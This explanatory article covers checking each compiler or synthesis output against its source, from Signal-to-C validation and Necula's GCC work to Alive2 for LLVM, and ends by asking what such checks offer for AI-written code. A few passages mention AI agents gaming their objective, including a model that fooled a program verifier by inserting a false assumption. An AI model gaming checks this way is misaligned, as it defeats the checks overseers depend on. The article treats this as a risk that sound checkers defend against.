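# Checking each output instead of trusting the generator: compilers, logic synthesis and AI development pipelines

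## Proving a tool correct and checking what it produced

A compiler translates source code, the text a programmer writes, into instructions that a processor can execute. A logic-synthesis tool does a similar job for chips. Its input is RTL (register-transfer level) code, which describes the registers that hold a circuit's values from one clock tick to the next and the logic between those registers. Its output is a netlist, the list of gates, registers and wires that make up the circuit. The output of either tool can look nothing like its input, because a compiler deletes computations whose results are never used and moves work out of loops, and a synthesis tool rebuilds logic to save area or power.

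Engineers can gain confidence in such an output in two main ways. They can prove once that the tool always translates correctly, or they can leave the tool unproved and compare each output with its input. The comparison does not depend on how the tool works, and researchers now apply it to software that AI systems write. In all these cases, the *generator* is whatever produces the output, whether a program, a person or an AI pipeline. An *artifact* is one output, and its *reference* is the input or specification against which engineers judge it. A *checker* is a program that decides whether the artifact has the required relation to its reference.

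### Why the errors are hard to notice

A miscompilation is harder to notice than a crash because the compiler finishes normally but emits wrong code. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) gives a five-line example in which a function stores 1 in one variable and 255 in another and returns whether the first is larger. It should return 0, but the version of the GCC compiler that shipped with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 compiled it into code that returns 1. The researchers reported more than 325 compiler bugs in three years, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

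Newer compilers still have such bugs. *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* (Ni and Li, 2025) reported 66 bugs in GCC and LLVM, the two most widely used C compilers. Thirty were miscompilations, one of which had been in GCC since at least 2006. *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) counted at least 124 miscompilations that LLVM's developers fixed between July 2024 and September 2026, including only those that could plausibly affect programs written in Rust.

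When a program misbehaves, its author usually suspects the program. Similarly, a synthesis bug can cause a hardware failure that chip engineers blame on their own design, according to *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs* (2025). *Structural Mutation Based Differential Testing for FPGA Logic Synthesis Compilers* (2025) lists 16 bugs that its method found in three months in synthesis and related tools, including Yosys, Vivado and Quartus. Compiler bugs also affect AI companies. InfoQ (2025) reported that a latent bug in XLA:TPU, a compiler for Google's AI chips, affected requests to Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Two unrelated faults overlapped with it, and the mixture of symptoms did not point to a single cause.

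### The two guarantees

Xavier Leroy built CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, states both guarantees as formulas. Write C(s) for the code that a compiler produces from a source program s. A verified compiler satisfies:

for every source s: C(s) refines s.

"Refines" means, roughly, that the compiled code does nothing the source does not allow. Leroy's own formula also lets the compiler stop with an error message, so the promise covers only the code it actually delivers. A sound checker satisfies a different formula:

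for every pair (s, t): if Accept(s, t), then t refines s.

The compiler C does not appear in this formula, so the guarantee is the same whether the artifact t comes from a compiler full of bugs, an engineer who edited a netlist by hand, or an AI agent. This guarantee, that the checker never accepts a wrong artifact, is called *soundness*. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects everything is sound. Similarly, as Leroy points out, a compiler that always stops with an error counts as verified, although it is useless. Experiments are needed to find out how often a tool succeeds on programs people care about.

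Leroy shows that any compiler combined with a sound checker is itself a verified compiler, provided the combination delivers the code only if the checker accepts it and reports an error otherwise. Someone who wants a verified compiler's guarantee can therefore prove the checker correct instead of the compiler, which is worthwhile when the checker is smaller and simpler. A checker with a machine-checked proof of correctness is called a *verified checker*. The one in Axon, a compiler written by an AI agent, has roughly 1,000 lines, according to *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026). Checking the output after every run of a compiler has been called translation validation since Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman's 1998 paper *Translation Validation*.

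### Equivalence and refinement

Two designs are *equivalent* if they give the same outputs for all permitted inputs. The circuit "x AND (x OR y)" is equivalent to a wire carrying x, which anyone can confirm by trying the four combinations of x and y. A synthesis tool that makes this replacement saves two gates.

For compilers this relation is usually too strict. Take the C expression f() + g(), where f prints the letter a and g prints b. The C standard leaves the order of the two calls open, so the source has two permitted behaviors, printing "ab" and printing "ba". A compiler picks one order, and the compiled program only ever prints "ab". The two programs do not have the same behaviors, yet the compiler has done nothing wrong. The fitting relation is *refinement*:

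behaviors(t) ⊆ behaviors(s),

where a behavior records what the outside world can observe: the program's inputs and outputs, and whether it finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong". A compiled program that printed "aab" would fail the condition.

Leroy loosens the relation once more by requiring refinement only for *safe* sources, those that can never go wrong. Suppose the source divides by zero but never uses the result. An optimizer that deletes the division produces a program that no longer crashes, and not crashing was not among the source's behaviors, so refinement would fail. Under Leroy's definition, the formula holds for any output if the source is unsafe, so a checker built on it may accept any output. If the source is safe and both programs are deterministic, each has exactly one behavior for given inputs, so refinement and equivalence are the same.

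### How a checker decides

Many checkers compare the original with the tool's output by searching for an input on which the two differ. For plain logic, a *SAT solver* can do this search. It finds values that make a Boolean formula true or reports that none exist. Suppose a faulty tool has replaced "x AND (x OR y)" with y. The checker gives the solver the formula "x AND (x OR y) differs from y", and the solver returns x = 1, y = 0. This input is a *counterexample* because the original outputs 1 and the replacement outputs 0. With the correct replacement, x, the formula has no solution, so the circuits are equivalent.

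Checking software also requires reasoning about arithmetic and memory. *SMT solvers* do this by extending SAT solving to integers, bit-vectors, arrays and similar data. Given "n > 0 and n < 0", an SMT solver for integers reports that no solution exists. A SAT solver would treat the two conditions as unrelated true-or-false variables and set both to true.

A solver's counterexample deserves more trust than its answer that none exists, because anyone can run both programs on the counterexample and see whether they disagree. Kirsch (2026), in *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers*, uses this kind of check in a system whose translators were written by language models. When a solver reports that a program can reach some state, the system translates the solver's input back and replays it in an interpreter for the original program (or, for C, in the compiled binary). If the state occurs, the report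 is correct even if a translator or the solver is faulty. When the solver reports that no such input exists, there is nothing to replay, and if the report is wrong, a checker that relies on it accepts a wrong artifact.

The remedy is a *certificate*, evidence that makes the answer easier to check. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, has a small example with four conditions that cannot all hold:

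1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate adds two lines. Line 5 is x and cites lines 1 and 2. If x were false, y would have to be true by line 1, and line 2 would fail. Line 6 is a contradiction and cites lines 5, 3 and 4. Since x is true, y must be true by line 3, and line 4 fails. A program that checks the certificate only has to follow these citations. Because it does no searching, it can be small enough to verify. The precaution is worthwhile, since Philipp's project found soundness bugs in five solvers, including the widely used z3, and in three proof checkers. A compiler can also supply certificates, such as a list matching variables in the compiled code to variables in the source.

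Some checks end without a useful answer. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether one refines the other, so a sound checker that always stops must reject some correct artifacts. Such a rejection is a *false alarm*. For example, a checker without the rule that n + n equals 2n will reject a compiler's correct replacement of one with the other. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes false alarms in practice, in which the checker rejected sound optimizations that had sound certificates. Whether to extend the checker depends on how often this happens and how much work the extension takes. An *inconclusive result* occurs when a check ends with neither acceptance nor a counterexample, usually because it ran out of time, as could happen after an hour of comparing two multipliers of different construction. An inconclusive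 result is not evidence that the artifact is correct.

### What an acceptance rests on

The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for an acceptance to mean what it should. For a checker of compiled code, it includes the program that reads the two files, the mathematical description of what each language means, and the solver, unless certificates take the solver's place. Philipp's agents had proved a checker's decision procedure, but the proof did not cover the code that reported the result, so that code was still part of the trusted base. When Philipp's project planted faults, a version with its exit calls swapped passed verification and printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. The proof now covers the choice of exit call, and the few lines that print the result remain on a list of trusted code.

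A verified compiler still depends on code and specifications that must be trusted without proof. Yang and colleagues found bugs in the unproved parts of CompCert that made it silently produce wrong code. They also warn that any such proof depends on descriptions of the source and target languages, which are complex and prone to error.

### What each approach costs

The main burden of proving a tool correct comes when the tool changes. Pnueli and colleagues observed that even a minor revision of a compiler means redoing its proof, which tends to discourage changes to the design. The initial proof is also laborious. In *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, Rinard (2026) had an AI agent build the same optimizations twice, once with a proof that they were correct and once with a check on each output. The proved versions took about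 ten times the effort.

A check leaves developers free to change the compiler, but it adds work to every compilation. Users also need a plan for when the check rejects a result. The simplest, which Leroy offers, is to stop with an error. Many optimization steps have input and output in the same language, so the compiler can instead discard the rejected result and continue with the unoptimized code. The program then runs more slowly but is still correct. A step that translates between languages can't return its input this way, so users must try another route, such as compiling again with optimizations off. A single compiler can combine the two approaches, with a proof for some steps and a check for others.

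### Checking an artifact, testing a tool, questioning the reference

Compiler quality control is mostly testing. Yang and colleagues generated random programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the compiled programs' output. Any difference revealed a bug in one of the compilers. This method finds bugs effectively, but a clean run proves little. When Ni and Li first tested GCC and LLVM on functions taken directly from a database of 553,246, they found no bugs. They found 66 after incorporating such functions into longer programs. A passed test also doesn't show that the compiler will handle the next program correctly, whereas a sound check covers one compiled program on all its permitted inputs.

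Tan and colleagues built 13 existing programs with compilers that had a known bug and with the same compilers after the fix, for 552 combinations. In 447 of these, the two builds were identical byte for byte, so no input could expose the bug. Nine more differed only in layout. In the other 96, the code differed but gave the same results on every input the researchers ran. This is reassuring, but the results could still differ on other inputs. The experiment also suggests that known bugs rarely affect existing programs by accident.

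Comparing an artifact with a reference cannot show whether the reference is what people wanted. If a programmer types a minus sign where a plus belongs, a correct compiler preserves the mistake and a sound checker accepts the result. Whether an artifact passes also depends on which reference is used. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) gives an example in which the specification is "print a prime number", the source program prints 7 and the compiled program prints 11. The compiled program meets the specification but does not refine the source. Philipp's project has a person review each specification and then locks it so that the agents working to it cannot weaken it. Locking does not help if the specification was wrong when the reviewer approved it.

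### The question for automated AI development

AI systems now do much of the work of building AI systems. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). People cannot review code at this rate. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leo de Moura, who created the proof language Lean, gives the example of a 100,000-line C compiler that parallel AI agents built in two weeks for under $20,000, with nobody formally verifying the result.

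A sound checker would help here because its guarantee does not depend on the generator. The guarantee would hold even for an agent that games its objective, though such an agent makes any gap in the trusted base more dangerous. Philipp cites a model that learned to satisfy a program verifier by inserting a false assumption, from which anything can be proved. But a checker can give this guarantee only if there is a reference to compare the artifact with. Compiled code can be compared with its source and a netlist with its RTL, but it is much less clear what the reference for a trained model would be. How far independent checks could justify trust in automated AI development therefore depends on which products of the pipeline have both a reference and a sound checker.

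## The first translation validators: a control-code generator and GCC

Pnueli and colleagues introduced translation validation in 1998 with a compiler that translates Signal, a language for safety-critical control software, into C. In a follow-up paper, *Translation Validation: from Signal to C*, they applied their Code Validation Tool (CVT) to two industrial Signal compilers, one from the French company TNI and one from the research institute Inria. Each compiler had more than 20,000 lines of code and was still changing, so proving either one correct was impractical.

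### Checking control code one round at a time

A Signal program runs in rounds. In any round, some of its variables have a value and others are absent. The paper's example is a countdown: the program takes a number FB, outputs it as N, counts down to 1 in the following rounds and then accepts the next number. Given 3 and then 5, it outputs 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 and so on, and FB is present only in the first and fourth of these rounds. The compiler turns this into C code that repeats the following steps forever, where ZN holds the previous output and starts at 1 (slightly simplified):

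```
h = (ZN <= 1)
if (h) read(FB)
if (h) N = FB  else  N = ZN - 1
write(N)
ZN = N
```

To compare the two programs, CVT must first describe both in a common semantics. It represents each program as a set of variables, a condition on their initial values, and a formula that relates the values before a round to the values after it. The C steps contain no inner loop, so CVT can substitute each statement into the next until a single formula describes the whole round.

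The C code must refine the Signal program, with sequences of inputs and outputs as the behaviors. Unlike a Signal variable, a C variable always holds a value, so FB still contains 3 in the second round, although the Signal program has no input in that round. CVT therefore counts an input as present only if the C code has just read it, and an output only if the code has just written it.

The proof method maps each state of the C program to a state of the Signal program. CVT checks that the initial C state maps to a permitted initial Signal state, and that every round of the C program maps to a permitted round of the Signal program. By induction, the whole endless run is then permitted. CVT can build the mapping automatically because both compilers keep the names of inputs, outputs and variables that store earlier values, and the values of these determine the values of all other variables.

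A general theorem prover was far too slow on the remaining formulas, so CVT simplifies them. It replaces each arithmetic operation with an unknown function and uses only the fact that equal arguments give equal results. Both versions of the countdown subtract 1 from the previous output, so the proof succeeds without knowing what subtraction does. This works because the Signal compilers leave most arithmetic unchanged, but a compiler that rewrote it would cause false alarms.

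After this step, the formulas depend mostly on which variables are equal, so they can be checked by trying a few values for each variable. The countdown has six variables with six values each, which gives 46,656 combinations, and a further analysis cuts these to 32. For some formulas with 150 variables, CVT needed fewer than 100 combinations and finished in under a second.

The industrial trial used a turbine-control program from the engine maker SNECMA, with about 6,000 lines of Signal and more than 1,000 variables. SNECMA split it by hand into five units. CVT proved 2,355 conditions in 12 minutes and 8 seconds, spending nearly half the time on the largest unit. The paper mentions no compiler bug, so the trial is evidence that such checks were practical, but provides little evidence of how many errors they catch. CVT also worked unchanged for both compilers, because TNI and Inria used the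 same definition of correct code.

To reduce the trusted base, the 1998 paper divides the work between an analyzer that searches for a proof and a small proof checker that people could almost verify by reading. The trusted base still includes the programs that translate Signal and C into the common form.

### Matching two loops

CVT's task was easier than that of a checker for an ordinary compiler, because the C code was always a single endless loop with no loops inside it. Each iteration matched one round of the Signal program, so CVT could compare the two programs at the same point every time.

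An optimizing C compiler offers no such fixed point. It may duplicate the body of a loop, move the exit test from the top to the bottom, or introduce variables that are not in the source. The number of iterations usually depends on the input, so a checker can't follow them one by one. It needs a *simulation relation*, a list of matched points in the two programs with a statement at each point that relates one program's variables to the other's.

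Take a loop that computes 4*i in every round:

```
i = 0
while (i < n) { print(4*i); i = i + 1 }
return 4*i
```

Multiplication can be slower than addition, so a compiler may keep the product in a new variable j and add 4 to it each time:

```
i = 0; j = 0
while (i < n) { print(j); i = i + 1; j = j + 4 }
return j
```

The matched point is the top of the loop. The relation there is that i and n have the same values in both programs and that j = 4*i. A checker has to establish three things:

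- **Entry.** Both programs set i to 0 and the new one sets j to 0. Since 0 = 4*0, the relation holds.
- **One step.** Suppose the relation holds and i < n. Both programs enter the loop, and both print the same number because j = 4*i. Afterwards i has become i + 1 and j has become j + 4, which equals 4*i + 4, or 4*(i + 1). The relation holds again.
- **Exit.** Both programs leave the loop when i reaches n or more. One returns 4*i and the other returns j, and these are equal.

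These checks cover every n. If a faulty compiler added 5 instead of 4, the step check would fail, because i = 0 and j = 0 would lead to i = 1 and j = 5.

A correct relation between the variables does not prove the two programs equivalent if their exit tests differ. Suppose the compiler also removes i from the new program and makes the loop run while j < 4*n. With 32-bit unsigned numbers and n = 2^30, 4*n wraps around to 0, so the new program prints nothing, while the original prints more than a billion numbers. A sound checker must reject this version unless it can show that n is small enough.

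### Inferring the relation for GCC

In *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, Necula (2000) built a checker that finds such relations by itself. GCC at the time transformed a program in up to 13 passes and could write out the intermediate result after each one. Necula's validator compared each result with the one before it. This required no change to GCC, and a failed comparison pointed to the pass at fault.

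Two runs count as equivalent if they make the same function calls in the same order and return the same value, with the same memory contents at every call and return. The validator first turns each branch-free stretch of code into a formula for its overall effect. This removes many harmless differences in order and naming. For example, one version may compute 5 + i before i * 5 and the other after it, in different registers, but both reduce to "return (5 + i) + (i * 5)".

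Next, the validator guesses which branches in the two versions correspond, using clues such as the functions called on each side, the serial numbers that GCC gives its instructions, and the line numbers that GCC keeps for debugging. Each match produces equations that must hold if the versions are equivalent. A solver simplifies them, working backward from the return statements, and the results form the simulation relation. If a guess is wrong, the solver cannot prove some of the equations, and the validator raises a false alarm.

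The solver needs many of the same rules that GCC uses. In Necula's example, a loop writes g*i + 3 into an array, and GCC replaces the multiplication with repeated addition of g. This is correct only if writing to the array never changes g. Both GCC and the validator rely on that condition, although nothing in the loop prevents i from running past the end of the array, where a write could change g. The behavior of such a program is undefined in C, so the rule is legitimate. But if a GCC rule were wrong, a validator that had copied it would accept the result.

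Necula ran the validator while compiling GCC 2.91, with 5,909 functions and about 4 million intermediate instructions, and the Linux 2.2 kernel, with 2,627 functions and about 1 million. The figures for GCC show where the inference struggled:

| Pass | Branches it failed to match | Equations left unsolved | Time for all of GCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch optimization | 1.2% | 1.3% | 8.4 min |
| Removing repeated computations | 1.5% | 3.5% | 7.3 min |
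| Loop optimization | 3.0% | 3.2% | 17.3 min |
| Register allocation | 0% | 0.1% | 9.9 min |
| Instruction scheduling | 0% | 0.01% | 8.8 min |

Checking a pass took about four times as long as the pass itself, or about eight times as long including the time to write and read the intermediate files. False alarms were a bigger obstacle. Some optimizations caused false alarms in about 10 percent of functions. For GCC's own code, that would mean almost 600 alarms, and a person would have to decide for each one whether the compiler or the validator was wrong.

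There is little evidence of how well the validator catches real bugs. Necula tried an older GCC on example programs known to trigger two bugs, one in register allocation and one in loop unrolling, which copies a loop's body to save exit tests. The validator flagged both, but in the unrolling case it also raised three false alarms on a program of only 100 lines. The paper reports no previously unknown bug. The validator also did not check GCC's parser or its final code generator.

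Necula's GCC validator had 10,500 lines, about as many as a typical GCC pass, and he argued that people could inspect it much more easily than the compiler. A compiler must decide which transformations to make and when, while the validator only has to recognize them.

### Having the compiler supply the relation

A year earlier, Rinard had proposed in *Credible Compilation* (1999) that the compiler should write down the relation itself, together with a proof, so that the checker would not have to infer it. In one example, the compiler replaces i + x + y with i + 3 because x is always 1 and y is always 2 at that point. The certificate contains this fact about x and y, a proof of it that follows every path leading to that point, and a proof that the old and new programs end with the same result.

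Another of Rinard's examples resembles the loop above. The original program increases i by 3 until it reaches 24 and sets g to 2*i each time. The optimized program drops i and increases g by 6 until it reaches 48. The certificate contains the relation g = 2*i, where i belongs to the original program and g to the optimized one. For each step, the checker uses this relation to confirm that 2*(i + 3) = g + 6. Rinard's logic treats numbers as unbounded integers, so a checker for real machine code would also have to handle overflow.

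The basic relation in Rinard's report covers only runs that finish. If the original program loops forever, any compiler output satisfies the relation. Rinard fixes this by requiring the relation in both directions, so that each program finishes exactly when the other does. This would cause a false alarm if a compiler replaced a loop that counts up to 48 with the assignment g = 48, because the logic cannot prove that the loop ends. Rinard did not expect this to matter much, since few optimizations add or remove whole loops.

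Certificates make the checker simpler but create work for compiler developers, because every pass must produce a proof along with its result. Rinard and Marinov's *Credible Compilation with Pointers* describes a compiler made of components that each prove their own transformation. Necula's validator could check an existing compiler whose developers had never prepared it for checking, but its branch matching depended on details of GCC, such as the numbering of instructions, and a new version of GCC could break it. Necula thought that compilers should ideally record how their branches correspond. Later tools use both approaches. Alive2 checks LLVM's optimizations without help from the compiler, while the AI agent that wrote Axon made it produce certificates.

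A checker can remain independent even when it uses a certificate from the compiler it is checking, because it verifies every statement in the certificate. A false relation leads to a rejection, just as a wrong guess does in Necula's validator. However, the checker must not rely on the compiler's account of what the two programs mean, because the rules it applies, unlike the certificate, have to be trusted. This favors certificates, because a checker that has to recognize optimizations by itself needs more rules, and its developers will be tempted to copy them from the compiler.

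### Ladder logic in 2026

Control software still has the structure that made CVT practical. Many factories run their safety interlocks on programmable logic controllers, which repeat a *scan*: read the inputs, run the program once from top to bottom, and set the outputs. Engineers often write these programs as ladder diagrams, a notation based on relay circuits. *ESBMC-PLC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) translates ladder diagrams into a form that the model checker ESBMC can search for safety violations. Because ESBMC checks only the translation, a translation error could lead it to declare an unsafe program safe.

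For each program, they compare the translation with C code that the open-source compiler MATIEC generates from the same file. Both versions start a scan with the same inputs and stored values, and an SMT solver looks for a case in which their results differ. A scan contains no loop, so one query covers all inputs. To check that the comparison can detect a difference, Dantas and colleagues repeat each query after flipping one result in the MATIEC version. The solver reported a difference in all 223 of these control runs on their benchmark.

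The benchmark had 229 ladder programs for this comparison. The two versions agreed on 210 and differed on 13, and the other 6 never reached the comparison. Some function blocks have an input that switches them off, and all 13 differences arose because MATIEC implements this input and ESBMC-PLC ignored it. The researchers also collected 413 ladder programs from GitHub. ESBMC-PLC accepted 115 and rejected the rest as outside the subset it supports. The comparison ran on 104, and the two versions agreed on all of them. These programs were small, with a median of six elements, and came mostly from teaching and hobby projects. The study included no programs from commercial plants, so it does not show how well the method would work on them.

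During development, the comparison also exposed numbers with the wrong width or precision. But the researchers list 17 defects in their translator, including six that could have made ESBMC declare an unsafe program safe. They credit those six to code audits and other tests, not to this comparison. The count partly depends on which check ran first, but it is still a reason not to rely on one method.

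Each query covers a single scan and starts timers, counters and signal-change detectors from their initial state, so the queries cannot detect some errors. For example, ESBMC-PLC and MATIEC disagreed about which earlier value a contact should use to detect a signal change. This difference can appear only after a previous scan, and the researchers found it by reading the standard for these languages.

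The researchers used MATIEC both for the comparison and as the model for their proofs about timers, so a mistake common to MATIEC and ESBMC-PLC would pass all of these checks. Both tools already depart from the standard in at least one way. Under the standard, a result too large for a 16-bit integer is an error, but both tools let it wrap around, so the comparison reports agreement. A fault in ESBMC could also hide a real difference, because ESBMC processes both sides of every query.

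Dantas and colleagues also ran PLCverif, a separate verification tool, on 207 of the benchmark programs, and its safety verdicts matched theirs on every one. This check was not fully independent, because PLCverif and MATIEC both received their programs from Beremiz, which converts the diagrams into text. An error in that conversion could have affected the results of both. The researchers propose using a commercial controller as a reference that does not depend on MATIEC.

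## LLVM: checking an industrial compiler's optimizations with Alive2

False alarms were a major obstacle for Necula's GCC validator. Alive2, a checker for the LLVM compiler, is designed to avoid them altogether, even though this means it will miss some errors.

Compilers for many languages, including C, C++, Rust and Swift, use LLVM. A front end for each language translates source code into LLVM's intermediate representation (IR), optimization passes rewrite the IR, and a backend turns it into instructions for a particular processor. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) puts LLVM at about 2.6 million lines of C++, too much to prove correct. But the IR has a written specification, the LLVM Language Reference, and each pass has IR as both input and output, so the Alive2 tool can compare a pass's output with its input.

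### Undefined behavior and poison

Suppose a program computes x*2/2 for a signed 32-bit integer x, and an optimizer replaces the expression with x. If multiplication wraps around on overflow, the replacement is wrong. For x = 2^30, x*2 is 2^31, one more than the largest signed 32-bit number, so it wraps to -2^31. Halving that gives -2^30, but the optimized program returns 2^30. In C, however, signed overflow is *undefined behavior*, so the language standard puts no limits on what the program does when it happens. The optimizer can therefore ignore every x for which x*2 overflows, and for all the others x*2/2 equals x.

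LLVM IR can express both kinds of multiplication. Without a flag, multiplication wraps around. With the flag "nsw" (no signed wrap), an overflow produces *poison*, a marker for an invalid result. Arithmetic on poison only gives more poison, but an operation such as branching on it is immediate undefined behavior, as is dividing by zero. Because a poison value has no effect if the program never uses it, the compiler can compute a product before a loop instead of inside it, even if the loop might never run.

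LLVM also has *undef*, which mostly stands for uninitialized memory. An undef value can be a different number each time the program reads it, so if x is undef, x + x may be odd, although shifting x left by one place always gives an even number. The "freeze" instruction turns poison or undef into an arbitrary number that then stays the same.

Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, state the resulting rules for refinement. For every input:

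- if the source triggers immediate undefined behavior, the target may do anything;
- if the source returns poison, the target may return any value or poison, but must not trigger immediate undefined behavior;
- if the source returns an ordinary value, the target must return the same value.

By these rules, x refines the nsw version of x*2/2, although the two are not equivalent. For x = 2^30, the source returns poison and the target returns 2^30. The reverse replacement is wrong because it turns a definite result into poison. An equivalence checker would reject both replacements. Lopes and colleagues considered such a tool impractical because LLVM's passes exploit undefined behavior so often. When undef or freeze gives the source several possible results, the target's result must be one of them.

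### How Alive2 checks a pass

A plug-in for LLVM's optimizer saves each function before and after a pass, which requires no change to LLVM. If the pass changed the function, Alive2 first removes the loops from both versions by copying each loop body a fixed number of times. It excludes every input for which either version would need more iterations. Necula's validator covered any number of iterations, but had to infer a simulation relation to do so.

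This makes the check automatic, but it misses errors that appear only in later iterations. For example, Alive2 would accept the previous section's loop with the faulty exit test j < 4*n under any practical bound, because the error appears only when the original loop runs for more than a billion iterations. The bound also has to suit the pass. Covering the step from one iteration to the next takes at least two copies of the loop body, and a pass that packs 32 iterations into one vector operation may require 64.

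Alive2 then describes every variable by two formulas, one for its value and one for whether it is poison. Each use of an undef value gets a fresh unknown. In the x*2/2 example, the SMT solver Z3 looks for an ordinary number x that satisfies:

source is not poison, and (target is poison or target ≠ source).

With the nsw flag, the first condition rules out overflow, so source and target are both x and no solution exists. Without the flag, the source is never poison, and x = 2^30 is a solution.

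To check a whole function, Alive2 runs a series of such queries covering undefined behavior, poison, undef, the returned value and the contents of memory. Splitting the problem makes it easier for Z3 to solve, and the developer can tell from the failed query what kind of error occurred.

Alive2 gives one of three answers. If Z3 shows that no violating input exists, Alive2 prints "Transformation seems to be correct!" If Z3 finds one, Alive2 prints it together with the intermediate values in both versions. Otherwise the check is inconclusive, often because Z3 ran out of time or memory. Lopes and Regehr show the first two answers in *Alive2 Part 1* with one pair of functions. The source returns x/y, and the target does the same but returns 8888 when y is 0. Alive2 accepts this because dividing by zero is undefined. When the two functions are swapped, it reports a counterexample with y = 0.

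Unsupported features can also make a check inconclusive. In 2021, Alive2 supported 54 of LLVM's 258 platform-independent intrinsics, which are built-in functions outside the core instruction set. It treats any other intrinsic as an unknown function that may change all of memory and return anything. If a counterexample depends on that assumption, Alive2 lists the unsupported features involved instead of reporting an error. It skips functions that use any of a few other features, which in 2021 included function pointers.

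Acceptance by Alive2 therefore covers one function, at the integer widths it uses, for inputs that stay within the loop bound. Even within those limits it isn't a guarantee, because Alive2 simplifies some behavior and so isn't strictly sound. For instance, it assumes that a call never changes a local variable of the calling function, even if the program has passed on that variable's address.

### Modeling memory

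Memory is harder to check than arithmetic because two pointers may refer to the same place. Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *An SMT Encoding of LLVM’s Memory Model for Bounded Translation Validation*, work through an example much like this one:

```
int f(int *a) {
  int *fresh = malloc(sizeof(int));
  *fresh = 42;
  int *other = g(a);
  *other = 37;
  return *fresh;
}
```

LLVM deletes the allocation and returns 42 directly. This would be wrong if "other" could point to the same memory as "fresh", since the function would then return 37. On a real machine, g might guess the address. LLVM's rules exclude this because a pointer's *provenance* allows it to access only the memory block it came from, whatever its numerical address. Alive2 represents a pointer as a block number and an offset within the block. The newly allocated block has a number that "other" cannot have, so writing 37 cannot affect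 the 42. Alive2 also keeps a separate array for each block. In the benchmarks, half of all pointers could refer to only one block, so the solver has many fewer cases to check.

Even malloc has no obvious formal semantics. It returns a null pointer when memory runs out, and some programs check for that, but many use the result without checking. If the model assumes that malloc always succeeds, an optimizer could delete those checks. If it assumes that malloc may fail at any time, a program without a check has an execution with undefined behavior, so an optimizer could replace the whole program with "exit". Lee and colleagues require each optimization to be correct under both assumptions.

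Alive2 also uses approximations that could hide errors. For example, its memory model places a function's own memory in one half of the address space and everything else in the other half. Its developers consider this harmless partly because the compiler is not malicious. That assumption may not hold for an AI agent that games its objective.

### What Alive2 found and missed

Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on about 36,000 functions from LLVM's unit tests. LLVM normally passes these tests, but many of them check only the form of the output. A test might check that a shift instruction has replaced a division, but not that the two give the same results. Alive2 reported 121 violations, 15 of which came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests that fail by design when an outside tool runs. The team reported 47 new bugs to LLVM's developers, and 28 had been fixed by publication. Lee and colleagues found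 21 bugs in memory optimizations, 10 of which had been fixed.

In one bug, LLVM regrouped a sum of four 8-bit numbers, a + b + c + d, as (a + c) + (b + d), which is faster with vector instructions, but kept the nsw flags. With a = c = 100 and b = d = -100, the original sum stays between -128 and 127 at every step. The new version computes 100 + 100, which overflows and gives poison. The fix was to drop the flags.

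To estimate what Alive2 misses, the team picked 36 publicly reported LLVM bugs at random, and Alive2 detected 29. Of the other seven, one involved an infinite loop, which Alive2 doesn't support, and one appeared only after about 65,000 iterations. Alive2 missed the remaining five because it assumes that function calls don't change local variables. The sample is small, though larger than the two known bugs Necula had tried.

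Complete programs were much harder than unit tests. The team compiled five with full optimization and checked every function that a pass, or in three of the programs a batch of passes, had changed. Z3 had one minute and 1 GB of memory per call:

| Program | Changed pairs | Proved | Violations | Out of time or memory | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bzip2 | 2,200 | 333 | 10 | 735 | 1,125 |
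| gzip | 2,600 | 884 | 4 | 965 | 754 |
| oggenc | 1,800 | 440 | 4 | 660 | 663 |
| ph7 | 5,600 | 1,393 | 28 | 1,372 | 2,755 |
| SQLite | 12,200 | 2,314 | 38 | 2,202 | 7,543 |

Alive2 proved about 22 percent of the pairs overall. Raising Z3's time limit from one minute to five increased the number of proofs by less than 5 percent.

The trusted base is large. Alive2 has about 23,000 lines of C++ and also relies on Z3 and on LLVM's code for reading IR. It does not require a certificate from Z3, and its developers found six soundness bugs in Z3 while working on it.

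### When the specification has to change

The Language Reference is written in English, and LLVM's developers had interpreted parts of it in different ways. Lopes and colleagues insisted only that all of LLVM follow the same version, which didn't have to be their own formal one. They wrote five patches to the Language Reference and contributed to three more.

Their main example is "select", an instruction that returns one of two values depending on a condition. LLVM used to replace "select x, y, false" with "x and y". When x is false and y is poison, "and" returns poison, but select returns false if it ignores the value it did not choose. The specification did not define whether select ignores that value. The researchers identified at least five possible rules and found that different parts of LLVM followed different ones, which led to miscompilations in real programs. If select returned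 poison whenever either value was poison, the replacement would be correct, but LLVM could no longer turn a simple if-statement into a select. The researchers had to present the options to the developers, reach agreement and help correct both the specification and the code. This replacement also caused most of the violations in the five programs.

In another case, the document said that passing a null pointer to an argument marked "nonnull" was immediate undefined behavior. LLVM added this mark to pointers that might be poison. Since poison can stand for any value, including null, the mark could introduce undefined behavior into a correct program. Lee and colleagues proposed that a null pointer passed this way should become poison instead. LLVM's developers agreed, and the team patched the document and the faulty optimizations.

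The developers did not always accept the researchers' interpretation. For example, the researchers reported certain vector optimizations as errors because they believed an undef entry in a list of positions could pass poison on to the result. After a discussion, the developers decided that it could not.

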